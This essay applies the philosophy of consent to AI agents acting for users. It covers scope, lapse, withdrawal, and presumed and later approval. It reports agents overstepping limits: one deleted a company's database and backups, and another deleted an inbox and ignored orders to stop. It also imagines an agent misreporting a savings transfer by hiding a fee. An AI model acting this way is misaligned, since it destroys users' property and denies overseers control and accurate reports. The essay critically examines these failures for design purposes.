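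A volunteer in a drug trial, for example, knows as little as Miguel did, but an ethics committee has approved the trial, the doctors owe her a duty of care, and she can leave when she likes.

Several writers on medical consent defend consent given in ignorance more directly. Villiger (2024), in *Informed Consent Under Ignorance*, is not convinced that ignorance prevents informed consent, though he thinks doctors should openly discuss what nobody knows. *Online consent* is similarly tolerant of people who click "I agree" after exercising a right not to know. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, takes the boldest position, arguing that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous.

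Keren and Lev's *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* (2022) draws a distinction that is more useful for AI agents, between being wrong about something and knowing that one doesn't have the answer. It holds that error can undermine consent in a way that acknowledged ignorance doesn't. Robb wrongly believed that Muse would ask him again before it accepted an offer. Luo, who was exploring, seems to have known that he didn't know what would happen. The argument that people can consent despite ignorance therefore helps more with Luo's dating profile than with Robb's keyboard. The distinction also gives developers a reason to tell users plainly that an agent may do things nobody has predicted, since the warning can replace a false belief with acknowledged ignorance.

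Even so, most of this debate concerns whether consent is valid, while the argument against binary grants concerns what the consent covers. Tilton and Ichikawa make the same distinction in cases of deception, where they think a victim may have validly consented to one act and then suffered a different one. The volunteer's ignorance doesn't invalidate her consent to the experimental drug, but that consent doesn't cover an operation, however good the ethics committee is.

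Steinberg's point about institutions still somewhat weakens the argument, because the limits may not have to be part of the permission. If a company made every deletion reversible for thirty days, refunded purchases that users disowned and blocked any act that would bind them to a contract, a simple on/off switch might be quite acceptable. The switch would still not record what Ana wanted, but a mistake about her wishes would do much less harm.

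### A description that covers everything

The principal might try to solve the problem with a broader description. "Handle my email" covers answering, archiving and deleting, and "act for me online" covers everything that Luo's agent did. If people can consent to types of act, there is no obvious reason they can't consent to a very broad one.

Tilton and Ichikawa's account of the logic of consent shows what is wrong with a single yes-or-no grant. If Ana lets someone come in to inspect the windows, it is true that she let him come in, because the general description follows from the specific one. But it doesn't follow from her letting him come in that she let him come in at midnight. Similarly, it may be true that Luo let his agent join other platforms, even though what he permitted was narrower. Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, also defends an account on which context helps settle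 what a person has consented to.

Ana could insist that she means the general description in full, for example by writing "anything at all, including kinds of thing I haven't thought of". If she understood what she was writing, she would be like the diner who lets the chef choose the meal, though she would be leaving much more open. On most theories of consent, she would then have consented to a great many acts. But using an ordinary switch isn't evidence that a person meant this.

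The objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks that principals should list every act in advance. Lillehammer calls it incoherent for a client to insist that a contract explicitly cover every possible eventuality. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) points out that people can authorise a procedure instead of each decision. Such an authorisation holds only within its declared scope, and nobody may presume that it transfers to another domain. Ana's instruction "File my mail by sender, and show me anything from a lawyer" covers thousands of messages she has never seen, but unlike a yes-or-no grant, it has a boundary.

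### Small chances over 300 acts

An agent that rarely goes wrong can still be very likely to go wrong at some point. Suppose that Ana's agent performs 300 acts in a month, and that each has a 1% chance of falling outside what she intended. The 1% is only there to make the arithmetic easy. Each act then has a 99% chance of being fine. If the acts are independent, the chance that all 300 are fine is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 0.049. So the chance of at least one act outside her intention is

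1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

On average, the agent will take three unintended acts in the month, and the chance of at least one passes 50% at the 69th act. If the agent were ten times as reliable, with a 0.1% chance per act, the chance of at least one unintended act in 300 would still be about 26%. Reducing that to 5% would require a rate of no more than about one unintended act in every 5,800.

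Independence is a strong assumption, because an agent that misunderstands "clear out" will probably misapply it to many messages in a row. Suppose the 300 acts come in 30 batches of ten, and each batch has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The chance of any failure in the month drops to about 26%, but each failure now involves ten acts, so the average number of wrong acts per month is still three.

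The calculation supports premise 2 by showing that Ana can be confident about any single act and should still expect the grant as a whole to produce something she didn't intend. It doesn't show that she permits the three bad acts by expecting them. The three acts also aren't equally bad. One may put a newsletter in the wrong folder, and another may send a payment to the wrong person. This is a reason to require more certainty as the stakes rise, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes, instead of accepting one error rate for everything.

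### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

Acts that are each acceptable alone can do harm together, and the calculation does not cover this case because it assumes that at least one act is wrong by itself. Suppose Ana keeps her photographs on her laptop and in an online backup. She is happy for her agent to delete the laptop copies to free up space, because the backup has them. She is equally happy for it to cancel the backup to save the monthly fee, because the photographs are on the laptop. If the agent tidies her disk and then her spending, it may do both and leave her with no copy of the photographs.

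Each step was acceptable only on the assumption that the other wouldn't happen. Permission to do each of two things doesn't imply permission to do both. Repeating an action can cause the same problem. A student who is allowed to borrow a book now and then isn't allowed to empty the shelves by taking one every day. Similarly, 300 purchases of €20, each too small to bother Ana, cost her €6,000.

Information combines less visibly. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) retells a well-known story about Target, an American retailer that used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant. He could have learned little from any one of those purchases. An AI agent's actions could have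 a similar result. If the agent may give Ana's address to buyers and tell anyone arranging a call when she will be away, one stranger could learn from it both where she lives and when her flat will be empty.

This is an argument against binary grants, but it is almost as strong an argument against asking Ana to approve each step. If she were asked to approve deleting some duplicates, and a week later to approve cancelling a subscription, she could reasonably say yes to both. Controls that only sort acts by type would miss the problem too, so a good control also has to take account of totals and sequences.

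### From personal data to acts

Pistilli and Trevelin use the Target story as part of a broader argument about consent and AI. They write about personal data in generative models, which produce text, images or sound after training on large collections of examples. They identify three problems with consent to this use of data, which apply to AI agents to varying degrees.

Pistilli and Trevelin's scope problem is that people can agree to the first use of their data but can't foresee what a model will later make from it. A voice actor might record audiobooks for a speech system and find that it can imitate him endorsing a politician. A principal similarly says yes once to an open-ended range of results. But people who use the voice model don't have to ask the actor before each new sentence, whereas Ana's agent works for her and can usually ask before it acts. When it recognises that it has reached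 something she didn't foresee, a short question can solve the problem. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe informed consent as becoming impossible. The debate about ignorance doesn't support a claim that strong, at least for acts that a person can permit by type.

Their autonomy trap is that a free choice to share data can reduce a person's freedom later. For example, someone shares their financial history and a lender's algorithm uses it to limit their credit, or a model produces a synthetic version of a person that says things the person would never say. The worry about representation applies directly to AI agents that speak in someone's name, as when Luo's profile introduced him to strangers in terms he didn't recognise. The loss of later options applies too, since an agent may accept an offer that its principal then has to honour, but human representatives have always been able to do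 this, and people have mostly thought the risk worth accepting.

The temporality problem is about withdrawing consent. Once a model has learned from someone's data, the influence remains in its parameters, and removing it may require complete retraining. Pistilli and Trevelin mention techniques for making a model "unlearn" particular data, but these are hard to apply at scale and can't take back material the model has already produced. Ana can stop future acts much more easily, since if she switches her agent off tonight, it will send nothing tomorrow. But acts already done can be just as hard for her to undo. When the man in Australia told his agent to undo what it had done to the waiting list, it replied that it couldn't restore the other member's place.

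## How long consent lasts and how it is withdrawn

Ana can end her agent's permission by switching the agent off, but permissions also run out without anyone doing anything. In an example from Manson's *The Scope of Consent*, a woman says yes to a kiss and the man delays. Twenty years is clearly too long to wait, but it is less clear whether her consent still holds if he first takes a week's holiday or goes for a forty-minute bike ride. At some point it expires, although she has never withdrawn it and may not have thought about it since.

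### Permissions that run out

Manson doesn't say exactly where the limit is, but his point about shared background knowledge explains how consent can have a limit that nobody mentioned. Saving a kiss for next week is unusual enough that the man would have had to ask for it, so on this explanation her consent never covered the late kiss. Lapse therefore differs from withdrawal, which ends a permission that the other person had until then. Lapse is also easier to miss, because nobody says anything when it happens.

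How long consent lasts seems to depend less on the number of days than on what the permission was for. Suppose Ana gives a neighbour her key so that he can water her plants while she is on holiday. Once she is home, he may no longer let himself in, even if she hasn't asked for the key back. If her flight home had been delayed by a week, he could have kept watering the plants until she returned.

Permission given to an AI agent can also lapse without being withdrawn. Ana tells her agent to answer landlords and arrange viewings while she looks for a flat. She signs a lease on 3 March, and on 20 March the agent books another viewing. She hasn't withdrawn her permission, but it has surely lapsed, and the lease in her inbox is good evidence of that. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp use the term "ghost execution" for cases where an agent's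 credentials still work after their purpose has gone. They think a grant should end when nothing justifies it any more, however long it was meant to last. An expiry date limits how long an agent can use a stale grant, but it is a rough substitute for ending the grant when its purpose ends. If Ana had set one for 30 April, the agent could have kept booking viewings for eight weeks after she found a flat.

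Even an "Allow Always" permission may lapse without anyone withdrawing it. *Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) gives the example of Antonio, who is deeply in love and tells his boyfriend that he can come into his home whenever he likes. The two later become bitter enemies. Dougherty uses the case to show why Antonio needs to be able to take his permission back. It seems to me at least as natural to say that the permission ended with the relationship, even if Antonio never said so. He said "whenever you like" to mean that his boyfriend needn't ring first, not to settle what would happen after a break-up.

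"Always" on a permission prompt may likewise mean "don't ask me each time" without specifying how long the permission lasts. Robb could only choose between a one-off permission and a permanent one, so he would have had to choose the permanent one even if he had wanted to avoid prompts for just one afternoon.

### Why people can change their minds

It is hard to explain why withdrawal works, though it looks simpler than lapse. As Dougherty puts it, present dissent trumps past consent. His first example is Alfred, who has asked a friend to pierce his ear and loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. In another, Bethany has told a neighbour that he can cut across her lawn, but withdraws her permission because she wrongly believes he stole her garden gnome. The neighbour still has to walk round, even though he can prove his innocence and knows she will later say that it would have been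 fine to cross.

Unlike consent, a promise can't be withdrawn by the person who gave it. If Alfred promises to help someone move house, he can't release himself by announcing that he takes the promise back. People could have treated consent the same way, so there must be a reason they don't.

Autonomy does not explain why Alfred's later decision about his ear should override his earlier one, because he made both. A friend who acted on the earlier decision would also be letting Alfred run his own life, just as Alfred runs it himself when he sticks to a plan he made last month. Autonomy favours the later decision only if we already assume that the latest decision is the one that counts, which is what we were trying to explain.

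Dougherty rejects the suggestion that the Alfred who made the appointment is morally a different person from the Alfred who has to sit through the piercing, and so can't consent on his behalf. By the same reasoning, Dougherty argues, a promise Alfred made yesterday couldn't bind him today, and nobody could validly agree to a tattoo, because a later self has to wear it.

People often consent on condition that they don't change their minds, but not always. Alfred could have said "pierce it whatever I tell you tomorrow", and Dougherty thinks Alfred's friend would still have to stop when he objected.

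Dougherty's own explanation compares two rules that people could live by. Under one, a person's latest word counts, and under the other, her first consent binds her. The rules are closer than they look, because each allows people to imitate the other. If consent were binding, Bethany could say "you may cross on Friday if I still want you to then". Since it isn't, Alfred can promise not to back out and agree to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does. (If he backs out anyway, he breaks his promise, but his friend still may not pierce the ear.)

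Without such precautions, someone whose consent is revocable may lose her nerve and miss an operation she really wanted, while Antonio, if his consent is binding, has to put up with an enemy who can walk into his home. Dougherty thinks the second kind of mistake is worse and probably more common, though he admits it is hard to know without empirical research how careful people would become if their consent were binding.

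He gives more weight to other people's mistakes. Maria, after several drinks in a bar, invites Daniel home for sex, but changes her mind by the time they arrive. If her first consent were binding, Daniel could argue about whether her invitation had been conditional, and he might sincerely misremember it. Because it isn't binding, she can withdraw it by saying no. It is usually easier to find out what someone wants now than what she wanted earlier, and easier to prove in court that the other person knew.

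This second argument is weaker for software. A log can record exactly what Ana permitted and when, so nobody has to rely on memory. Dougherty makes a similar point about written contracts, which he treats as an exception partly because their terms are easy to check. But the argument from careless consent applies fully to AI agents, since people tap "Allow" in a second or two and find out later what they have allowed.

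His other reason for making some contracts binding doesn't help the company that runs the agent. A landlord can't throw a tenant out at will, because the tenant relies heavily on the home and the landlord loses relatively little by waiting. If Ana stops her agent halfway through the month, the company loses very little. The buyer whose offer the agent has already accepted is much more like the tenant, and Ana may still owe him the goods after she switches the agent off.

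Dougherty's argument shows at most that letting people withdraw consent is the more useful rule. To show that people have a duty to follow that rule, he needs a wider moral theory on which people ought to follow useful rules, and he doesn't defend one. I don't think this gap matters much for the design of AI agents, because developers have to choose some rule and usefulness is a good reason to choose this one.

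### Bodies and belongings

Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that people can always revoke consent to what others do to their bodies, but that consent over property can be irrevocable. For example, if Ana gives Ben her camera as a present, she can't demand it back a week later.

Sun begins with a viral video in which a woman named Jessica stands on a cliff in a bungee harness and repeatedly tells her boyfriend not to push her. He pushes her. Jessica later explained that she had asked him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't make herself jump, and that she was glad he had. Sun thinks her boyfriend still seriously wronged her. Her later gladness doesn't change this, just as a surgeon who reshapes a patient's nose against his wishes wrongs him even if he loves the result.

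One of Sun's arguments is that Jessica knew enough to consent but not enough to consent irrevocably, so her consent was valid until she took it back. She could have watched dozens of videos of other people jumping and still not have known how frightened she would be on the edge. Similarly, a woman who tries on a dress may know everything about the dress, but not whether she will want to wear it, unaltered, in a year.

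Sun's main argument is about bodily integrity. She thinks the power to consent protects both people's considered choices and people themselves, as subjects who experience what happens to their bodies. A terrified person needs the second protection even when terror has made her unreasonable. So Sun disagrees with Dougherty about a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop. Dougherty finds it plausible that the surgeon may carry on, because pain has disturbed the patient's judgment. Sun thinks carrying on would violate the patient. She accepts that doctors may sometimes treat people against their will, for example after a suicide attempt, but says they then have a reason to feel guilty even though they did the right thing.

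Most of what Ana's agent does involves her mail, money and calendar, so Sun's argument doesn't show that she must always be able to stop it. Dougherty's argument does show this, at least as a default, because his rule covers property, such as Bethany's lawn, as well as the body, such as Alfred's ear. The gift isn't really a counterexample to that default, because it transfers the camera to Ben and leaves Ana with no claim to assert, whereas an agent that manages her mailbox is still using something that belongs to her.

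Another of Sun's points does carry over to property. Someone who wrongly treats a no as a yes may violate another person's rights, but someone who wrongly treats a yes as a no usually only misses an opportunity. So it should take a lot to give consent and very little to withdraw it. An agent that gets the message "hang on, what are you doing?" should stop, even if it thinks Ana is probably only curious.

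### Attempts to consent for good

English law once treated marriage as a wife's standing consent to sex, which she could not withdraw. Matthew Hale claimed in his history of the criminal law, published in 1736, that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife because she had given herself to him in marriage, "which she cannot retract". In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords heard the case of a man who had forced his way into his parents-in-law's house, where his wife had gone to live three weeks earlier, and tried to rape her. Lord Keith said that any reasonable person must now find Hale's idea "quite unacceptable". The court held that a husband could be prosecuted and that the supposed exemption was no part of English law (*H has no right to sexual intercourse with W*).

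The trial judge had reached the same verdict by different reasoning. He assumed that marriage did imply a general consent, but ruled that a wife could end it by moving out and making her refusal clear. That would have been enough to convict this man, but it would have left every other wife with a permission she had never given and would have to take steps to cancel. So the right to withdraw doesn't make a standing consent acceptable if the person never gave it. The same applies to a setting that a company switches on by default, even if users can switch it off.

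In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill discussed someone who really does choose to sell himself into permanent slavery. Mill thought the law should not enforce the sale, because we let people dispose of their own lives out of respect for their liberty, and the slave gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act. Dougherty similarly says that people oppose indentured servitude because it commits someone far in advance in a matter where flexibility is especially valuable. Neither argument counts much against small self-imposed limits, such as a savings account that Ana can't touch until June.

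Odysseus is the standard example of a limit that seems wise. He has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him when the Sirens' song makes him beg for release. Dougherty can accept this, since his principle applies only to dissent from someone in a suitable state of mind, and Odysseus will be mad. The philosopher Andy Egan invented a harder version, with "Subtle Sirens" whose song leaves people calm and rational but changes what they want. In this version, Odysseus explains that he would prefer to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks the sailors are effectively kidnapping him if they keep him tied up. When he put the case to a philosophy conference, the audience disagreed by 27 votes to 10. The vote isn't much evidence of who is right, but it suggests that the priority of present dissent is less obvious than it looks in the case of Alfred's ear.

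An AI agent could easily end up in the sailors' position. Suppose Ana tells her agent, "don't let me spend more than €200 a month on clothes, whatever I say later", and on the 20th she calmly asks it to buy a €300 coat. Sun discusses a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young nobleman with socialist ideals signs a document that will give his future inheritance to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she may plausibly see herself as committed to two different people.

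The money is Ana's, and her agent has made her no promise that could outweigh what she wants now. I think it should buy the coat, perhaps after reminding her of what she said. If she wants a limit she can't talk her way around, she can ask for a waiting period. Having to wait until tomorrow would give her most of the protection Odysseus wanted from his later wishes, and she would still make the final decision.

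In *R. v. J.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether consent can cover a period when a person can't object. A woman had agreed to let her partner choke her until she passed out, and he performed a sexual act on her while she was unconscious. The trial judge found that she had not agreed to that act, but the Ontario Court of Appeal thought the evidence didn't prove this. According to ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases*, the only question left for the Supreme Court was whether consent given in advance could be legally valid. The court ruled six to three that it could not. Canadian law requires a person to be conscious throughout sexual activity, partly so that she can ask her partner to stop at any point.

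The majority added that an unconscious person cannot know whether her partner kept to what she had agreed. Justice Fish, dissenting, objected that the woman had said yes and the court was telling her that she meant no. He also pointed out that the ruling would make it a sexual assault to kiss a sleeping spouse who had expressly agreed beforehand. He mentioned the British approach, in which the law presumes that a sleeping person did not consent but lets the accused produce evidence that she did.

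If all consent ended when a person lost consciousness, as consent to sex does under *J.A.*, no surgeon could operate under general anaesthetic, and Ana's agent would have to stop whenever she fell asleep. The majority avoided the first result by saying that Parliament had made special rules for sexual assault. There is also a good moral reason to treat surgery differently, because the patient has agreed to a particular operation, several professionals are in the room, and she can check the records afterwards. The majority's worry about unconscious people applies to an agent that works overnight only if it leaves no such records, or if Ana wakes too late to do anything about what it has done.

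Dementia, unlike sleep, doesn't end. People sign advance directives to set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Sun considers someone who refuses life-saving treatment in a directive, develops dementia, and then says she wants to be treated. Sun thinks it would be wrong to let her die. The patient may no longer be able to make an autonomous choice, but it is her body and her life, and she is objecting now. Someone who thinks consent protects only autonomy would find it much harder to explain why doctors shouldn't follow the directive.

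### When "stop" comes too late

The right to withdraw consent protects people only if they have time to use it. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's entire production database and the backups with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage that followed lasted more than thirty hours. The founder was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing about it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*.

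In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to delete from an inbox, and told it to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting anyway. She ordered it to stop twice, in different words, before going to the computer it was running on, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) explains that the agent had lost her original instruction during "context compaction", in which the software shortens its record of a long conversation.

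Both cases fail the same simple test. Withdrawal prevents an act only if

time to notice + time to reach the agent + time for the order to take effect < time until the act is beyond undoing.

At PocketOS, the right-hand side was a few seconds at most. The orders Yue sent from her phone never took effect. When an agent repeats an action many times, the test also shows how much is lost if withdrawal is slow. If Ana's agent permanently deletes ten messages a second and she needs ninety seconds to notice and stop it, she loses 900 of her 4,000 messages. If the agent moves them to a thirty-day bin instead, she probably loses none.

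So a developer can make withdrawal effective by making it faster or by delaying the point at which the act becomes final. Faster withdrawal needs a stop control that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Yue was typing her orders to the same system that had already lost track of her instructions, and only ending the process on the machine worked. Bucci and colleagues recommend that software check whether a permission still holds at the moment of each act, instead of once at the start of a session. The check also has to cover any other agents or tools the first agent has called on, or they may continue after Ana has stopped it.

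An order to stop can arrive after the agent has begun to act, and Bucci and colleagues describe this race as unavoidable. Before an act that nobody can reverse, the agent should therefore either wait or ask Ana again. But the concert may sell out while the agent waits an hour to pay for the tickets. If Ana could easily get the payment refunded, it makes more sense for the agent to pay at once.

Stopping can also do harm. If Ana's agent has cancelled her old home insurance but not yet bought the new policy, telling it to stop leaves her uninsured. She still has the right to stop it, and the agent should obey, but it should also tell her what it has left unfinished so that she can decide what to do.

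The test assumes that somebody is there to notice. Bucci and colleagues argue that permission systems should track whether the principal can still take part, and list five conditions: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. If Ana is on a plane, the agent carries on as instructed. If she seems impaired, it keeps to what she approved in advance for that situation and puts new instructions on hold. If she stops responding, authority passes to someone she has named, much as it can under a durable power of attorney.

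The proposal fills a gap, but its rule for impairment worries me. The software would assess Ana's condition from signs such as her presence, her responsiveness and departures from her usual behaviour. If it judged her impaired, it would put her instructions on hold, with no exception for an instruction to stop. Someone frightened because an agent is emptying her account may well type erratically. Sun's asymmetry suggests a better rule, which is to require more from an impaired person before accepting a new permission, but to let her withdraw an old one as easily as ever. There may be exceptions, such as a regular payment for her medication, which she could arrange in advance while she is well.

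An agent that loses contact with its principal also has to decide whether its instructions have lapsed. Suppose Ana has a stroke and is in hospital for two months, and her agent has standing instructions to pay her rent and to buy and sell things online. She can't withdraw either instruction. The agent should keep paying the rent, because the payments still serve their purpose and she would be worse off if they stopped. The buying and selling made sense while she could check the results every few days and object. Now that she can't, the agent should pause it and contact whoever she has named.

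## Presumed, hypothetical and after-the-fact consent

Ana's agent may get no answer from her because she is in hospital, asleep, in a meeting or just tired of questions. If it goes ahead anyway, it might rely on her not having objected, or on the belief that she would agree, ought to agree or will approve later. People call all of these consent. Most silences aren't consent, but silence is the only one of the four that can be consent she has actually given by the time the agent acts.

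### When silence counts

Suppose the agent writes to Ana on Monday: "Your gym membership runs out on Friday. I'll renew it for a year unless you tell me not to." She doesn't reply, and the agent pays for the renewal on Friday.

Saunders, in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, describes a board meeting where silence clearly counts as consent. The chairperson declares a motion carried unless anyone objects, and nobody speaks. The members have consented because they know what the motion is, know that their silence will count as agreement, and could easily object. This is tacit consent, which is actual consent given without words.

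The idea is easy to apply too broadly. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to obey its government. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The political philosopher A. John Simmons later set out conditions that rule such cases out. The person must be awake and aware that the situation calls for consent, must have a reasonable period and an easy way to object, and must not face terrible consequences for objecting.

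Ana's silence about the gym could meet these conditions, but only if she had read the message and already accepted that her agent treats no reply as a yes. The agent can't create that convention by announcing it, just as a seller can't bind her to a purchase by writing that he will take her silence as an order. If the message arrived while she was on a plane, or sat unread among sixty others, she didn't consent. An agent that treats silence as consent should at least check first that she has opened the message.

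### Organ donation

In Wales since December 2015, and in England since May 2020, the law has deemed most adults to have consented to donating their organs after death unless they recorded a refusal. The rule doesn't apply to children, people who had lived in the country for less than a year, or people who had long lacked the capacity to understand it. Relatives can tell the medical team that the person would not have agreed. *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent* (Saunders, 2023) reports that surgeons rarely take organs against a family's objection, even when the law allows it.

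Many people call opt-out organ donation "presumed consent", which means treating someone as having consented because they haven't objected, or because most people in their place would consent. Saunders thinks the name is a mistake because it ties the policy to a single, weak justification. If donation requires consent and the state only presumes it, the state will sometimes be wrong. He imagines a population in which 20% sign up as donors and 30% would opt out if they had to, so nobody learns what the other 50% wanted.

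Suppose four in five of that silent half would have been happy to donate. Then, out of every 100 possible donors, an opt-out system takes organs from ten people who would have objected, and an opt-in system loses the organs of forty who would have agreed. Sun's point is that wrongly treating a yes as a no usually only misses an opportunity. That has less force here, since the missed opportunity may be a chance to save another patient's life. This could be a good reason to adopt an opt-out system, but it doesn't mean the ten consented.

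Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that an opt-out system need not presume consent, because under the right background conditions failing to register an objection is itself tacit consent, whatever the person privately felt. He had earlier doubted that these conditions hold, because people may not know that their silence counts as consent or what donation involves. Opting out may also carry some stigma, and it forces people to think about their own death.

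Much of the dispute since then has been about information. Some critics say that the pandemic drowned out the publicity for England's new law. Saunders accepts that this may have been a problem, but he blames the timing of the switch, not the system. Other critics want the state to make everyone choose. Saunders replies that someone who ticks "yes" to finish a driving licence application may know as little as someone who stays silent. He adds that if a letter to every citizen can inform people under a system of required choice, it can also do so under an opt-out system.

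He is right that consent can be active and ignorant, or silent and well informed. But the two kinds of ignorance aren't quite the same. The careless applicant at least did something she knew was a way of answering a question, while a person who never heard of the law gave no answer. Only some of the people whom English law deems to have consented really have, and the absence of a name from the register doesn't show which ones.

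Saunders's earlier article makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on what anyone knew. The philosopher David Estlund noticed that we already ignore some consent, such as consent given at gunpoint, and suggested that we may sometimes ignore a lack of consent too. If it would be wrong for someone to refuse, others may be able to treat him as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. In one of his examples, your room-mate never lets you play your radio, which is so unreasonable that you may sometimes play it anyway.

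Saunders applies this to organ donation, arguing that most of us have a duty to donate because dead people have little use for their organs and other people will die without them. Our silence therefore doesn't matter. An explicit refusal still binds, even one based on squeamishness, because a right over one's own body includes the right to make bad choices about it. People with religious objections can also opt out, and they do no wrong by refusing.

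Potts and colleagues object in *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation* that this argument really supports "mandatory consent", and that the policy would be totalitarian in scope. Saunders replied in *Normative consent and organ donation* (2011) that an explicit refusal can be binding even where a mere lack of consent is irrelevant. This answers the charge of compulsion, but it doesn't explain very well why the word "consent" belongs in the theory, since the duty to save lives and the right of veto are what justify the policy. He compares the arrangement to inheritance, where an estate goes to the next of kin unless there is a will. That seems a fair description of a good default rule, but nobody thinks that people who die without a will have consented to how their estate is distributed.

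Normative consent would be a dangerous principle for an AI agent to act on. Saunders supports the duty to donate with Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything comparable. The same principle could justify Ana's agent sending a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity. Even if she agreed that she ought to give the money, the decision would still be hers. A company that let its software act on what users ought to want would be making that decision for millions of people.

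### The unconscious patient

Presuming consent is least controversial in an emergency room. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) starts from the case of a patient who arrives unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors would normally need her permission, but she can't give it, and there is no time to wait. The natural justification for treating her is that she would have agreed if she had been conscious. The doctors are presuming her hypothetical consent, which is consent that a person would give if asked but hasn't given.

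The best-known objection comes from Ronald Dworkin's criticism of John Rawls, who used an imaginary contract to justify principles of justice. Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. The same seems to hold for consent, because consent is a power and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent with telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different.

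Another objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The patient would agree because she wants to go on living, so the doctors could cite that desire instead. Enoch answers that she might have agreed out of fear of death, love for her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctors don't need to know which. The transfusion is permissible because she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

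Enoch then imagines a second patient who is also unconscious and would also be better off alive, but she is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids transfusions. Surely the doctors now have a reason to hesitate that they didn't have with the first patient. Neither patient has said anything, so the difference must lie in what each would have said.

A third patient would refuse only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat him once he is unconscious, although they can predict his refusal as confidently as the Christian Scientist's. He would refuse out of a fear he would rather not have, whereas she would refuse out of a commitment she regards as part of who she is. So even where hypothetical consent does count, an accurate forecast of someone's answer isn't always what matters.

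Enoch explains the cases by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy that people care about. Nonalienation is living in line with one's deepest commitments, and sovereignty is having the last word. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his. She couldn't justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently in a calmer moment. So hypothetical consent can protect nonalienation, but it can't replace a decision that belongs to someone else.

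This fits the emergency well. An unconscious patient can't exercise her sovereignty, so the doctors mainly have to avoid treatment that she would reject as a violation of who she is. Once she wakes up, they have to ask for her consent.

The two concerns are also distinct in cases involving AI agents. Luo complained that the dating profile his agent wrote didn't show who he was, and a better forecast of what he would say about himself might have fixed that. A better forecast of the lowest price Robb would take would have addressed only half of his complaint, because he had expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer.

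### Approval afterwards

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consent can work even when it comes after the act. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's in his dissertation and only then asked for permission. Chwang had no wish to see the draft cited, but he didn't mind, and he said so. He thinks that not minding is at the heart of all consent, whenever it comes. A person who doesn't mind gives up the right to complain or to demand compensation. (In law, a principal's later adoption of an unauthorised act is called ratification, and it has rules of its own.)

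Being glad that someone did something is different from approving of it. If a prankster throws Ana's bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag, she can be glad he did it and still want him to pay for what the water ruined. If Ana never looks at her agent's log, she has no attitude at all toward the acts recorded there, so they don't have her approval either.

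Approval may also never come. John Stuart Mill described an officer who grabs a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. The man would presumably not mind once he knew, but lightning might kill him before he could say so. Chwang replies that prior consent is open to the same kind of bad luck, since someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed. Neither the officer nor the surgeon actually has consent, but neither is at fault if we judge them by what they could reasonably expect.

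A more serious objection is that the act itself may produce the approval. A mad scientist could brainwash people into approving of whatever he had done to them. Parents in a cult restrict their children and also teach them the values that will make them grateful for the restrictions. Ordinary parents do something similar, and most people don't think this is illegitimate.

Chwang replies that whether later approval counts as consent depends on how the act causes it. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas the man on the bridge uses his own judgment when he decides that he doesn't mind. Brainwashing someone beforehand would equally invalidate prior consent, so the problem isn't specific to later consent. If the victim objected before being brainwashed, that earlier opinion should count for more. Chwang admits that he leaves unclear which ways of causing approval are acceptable.

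The reply refutes the claim that later approval never counts. But approval of an AI agent's action could easily fall into the unclear area, because the agent is often the one that tells its principal what it has done. Suppose Ana's agent moves her savings to a new bank without asking and reports, "I found you a better rate!", but doesn't mention the fee for closing the old account. Ana says "great". She reasoned normally, but the agent had selected the facts she reasoned from, much as Miguel's doctor controlled his decision by hiding a known risk. Her approval covers the better rate at most. If she later learns about the fee and doesn't object because moving the money back would take a week, she may only be resigned to it.

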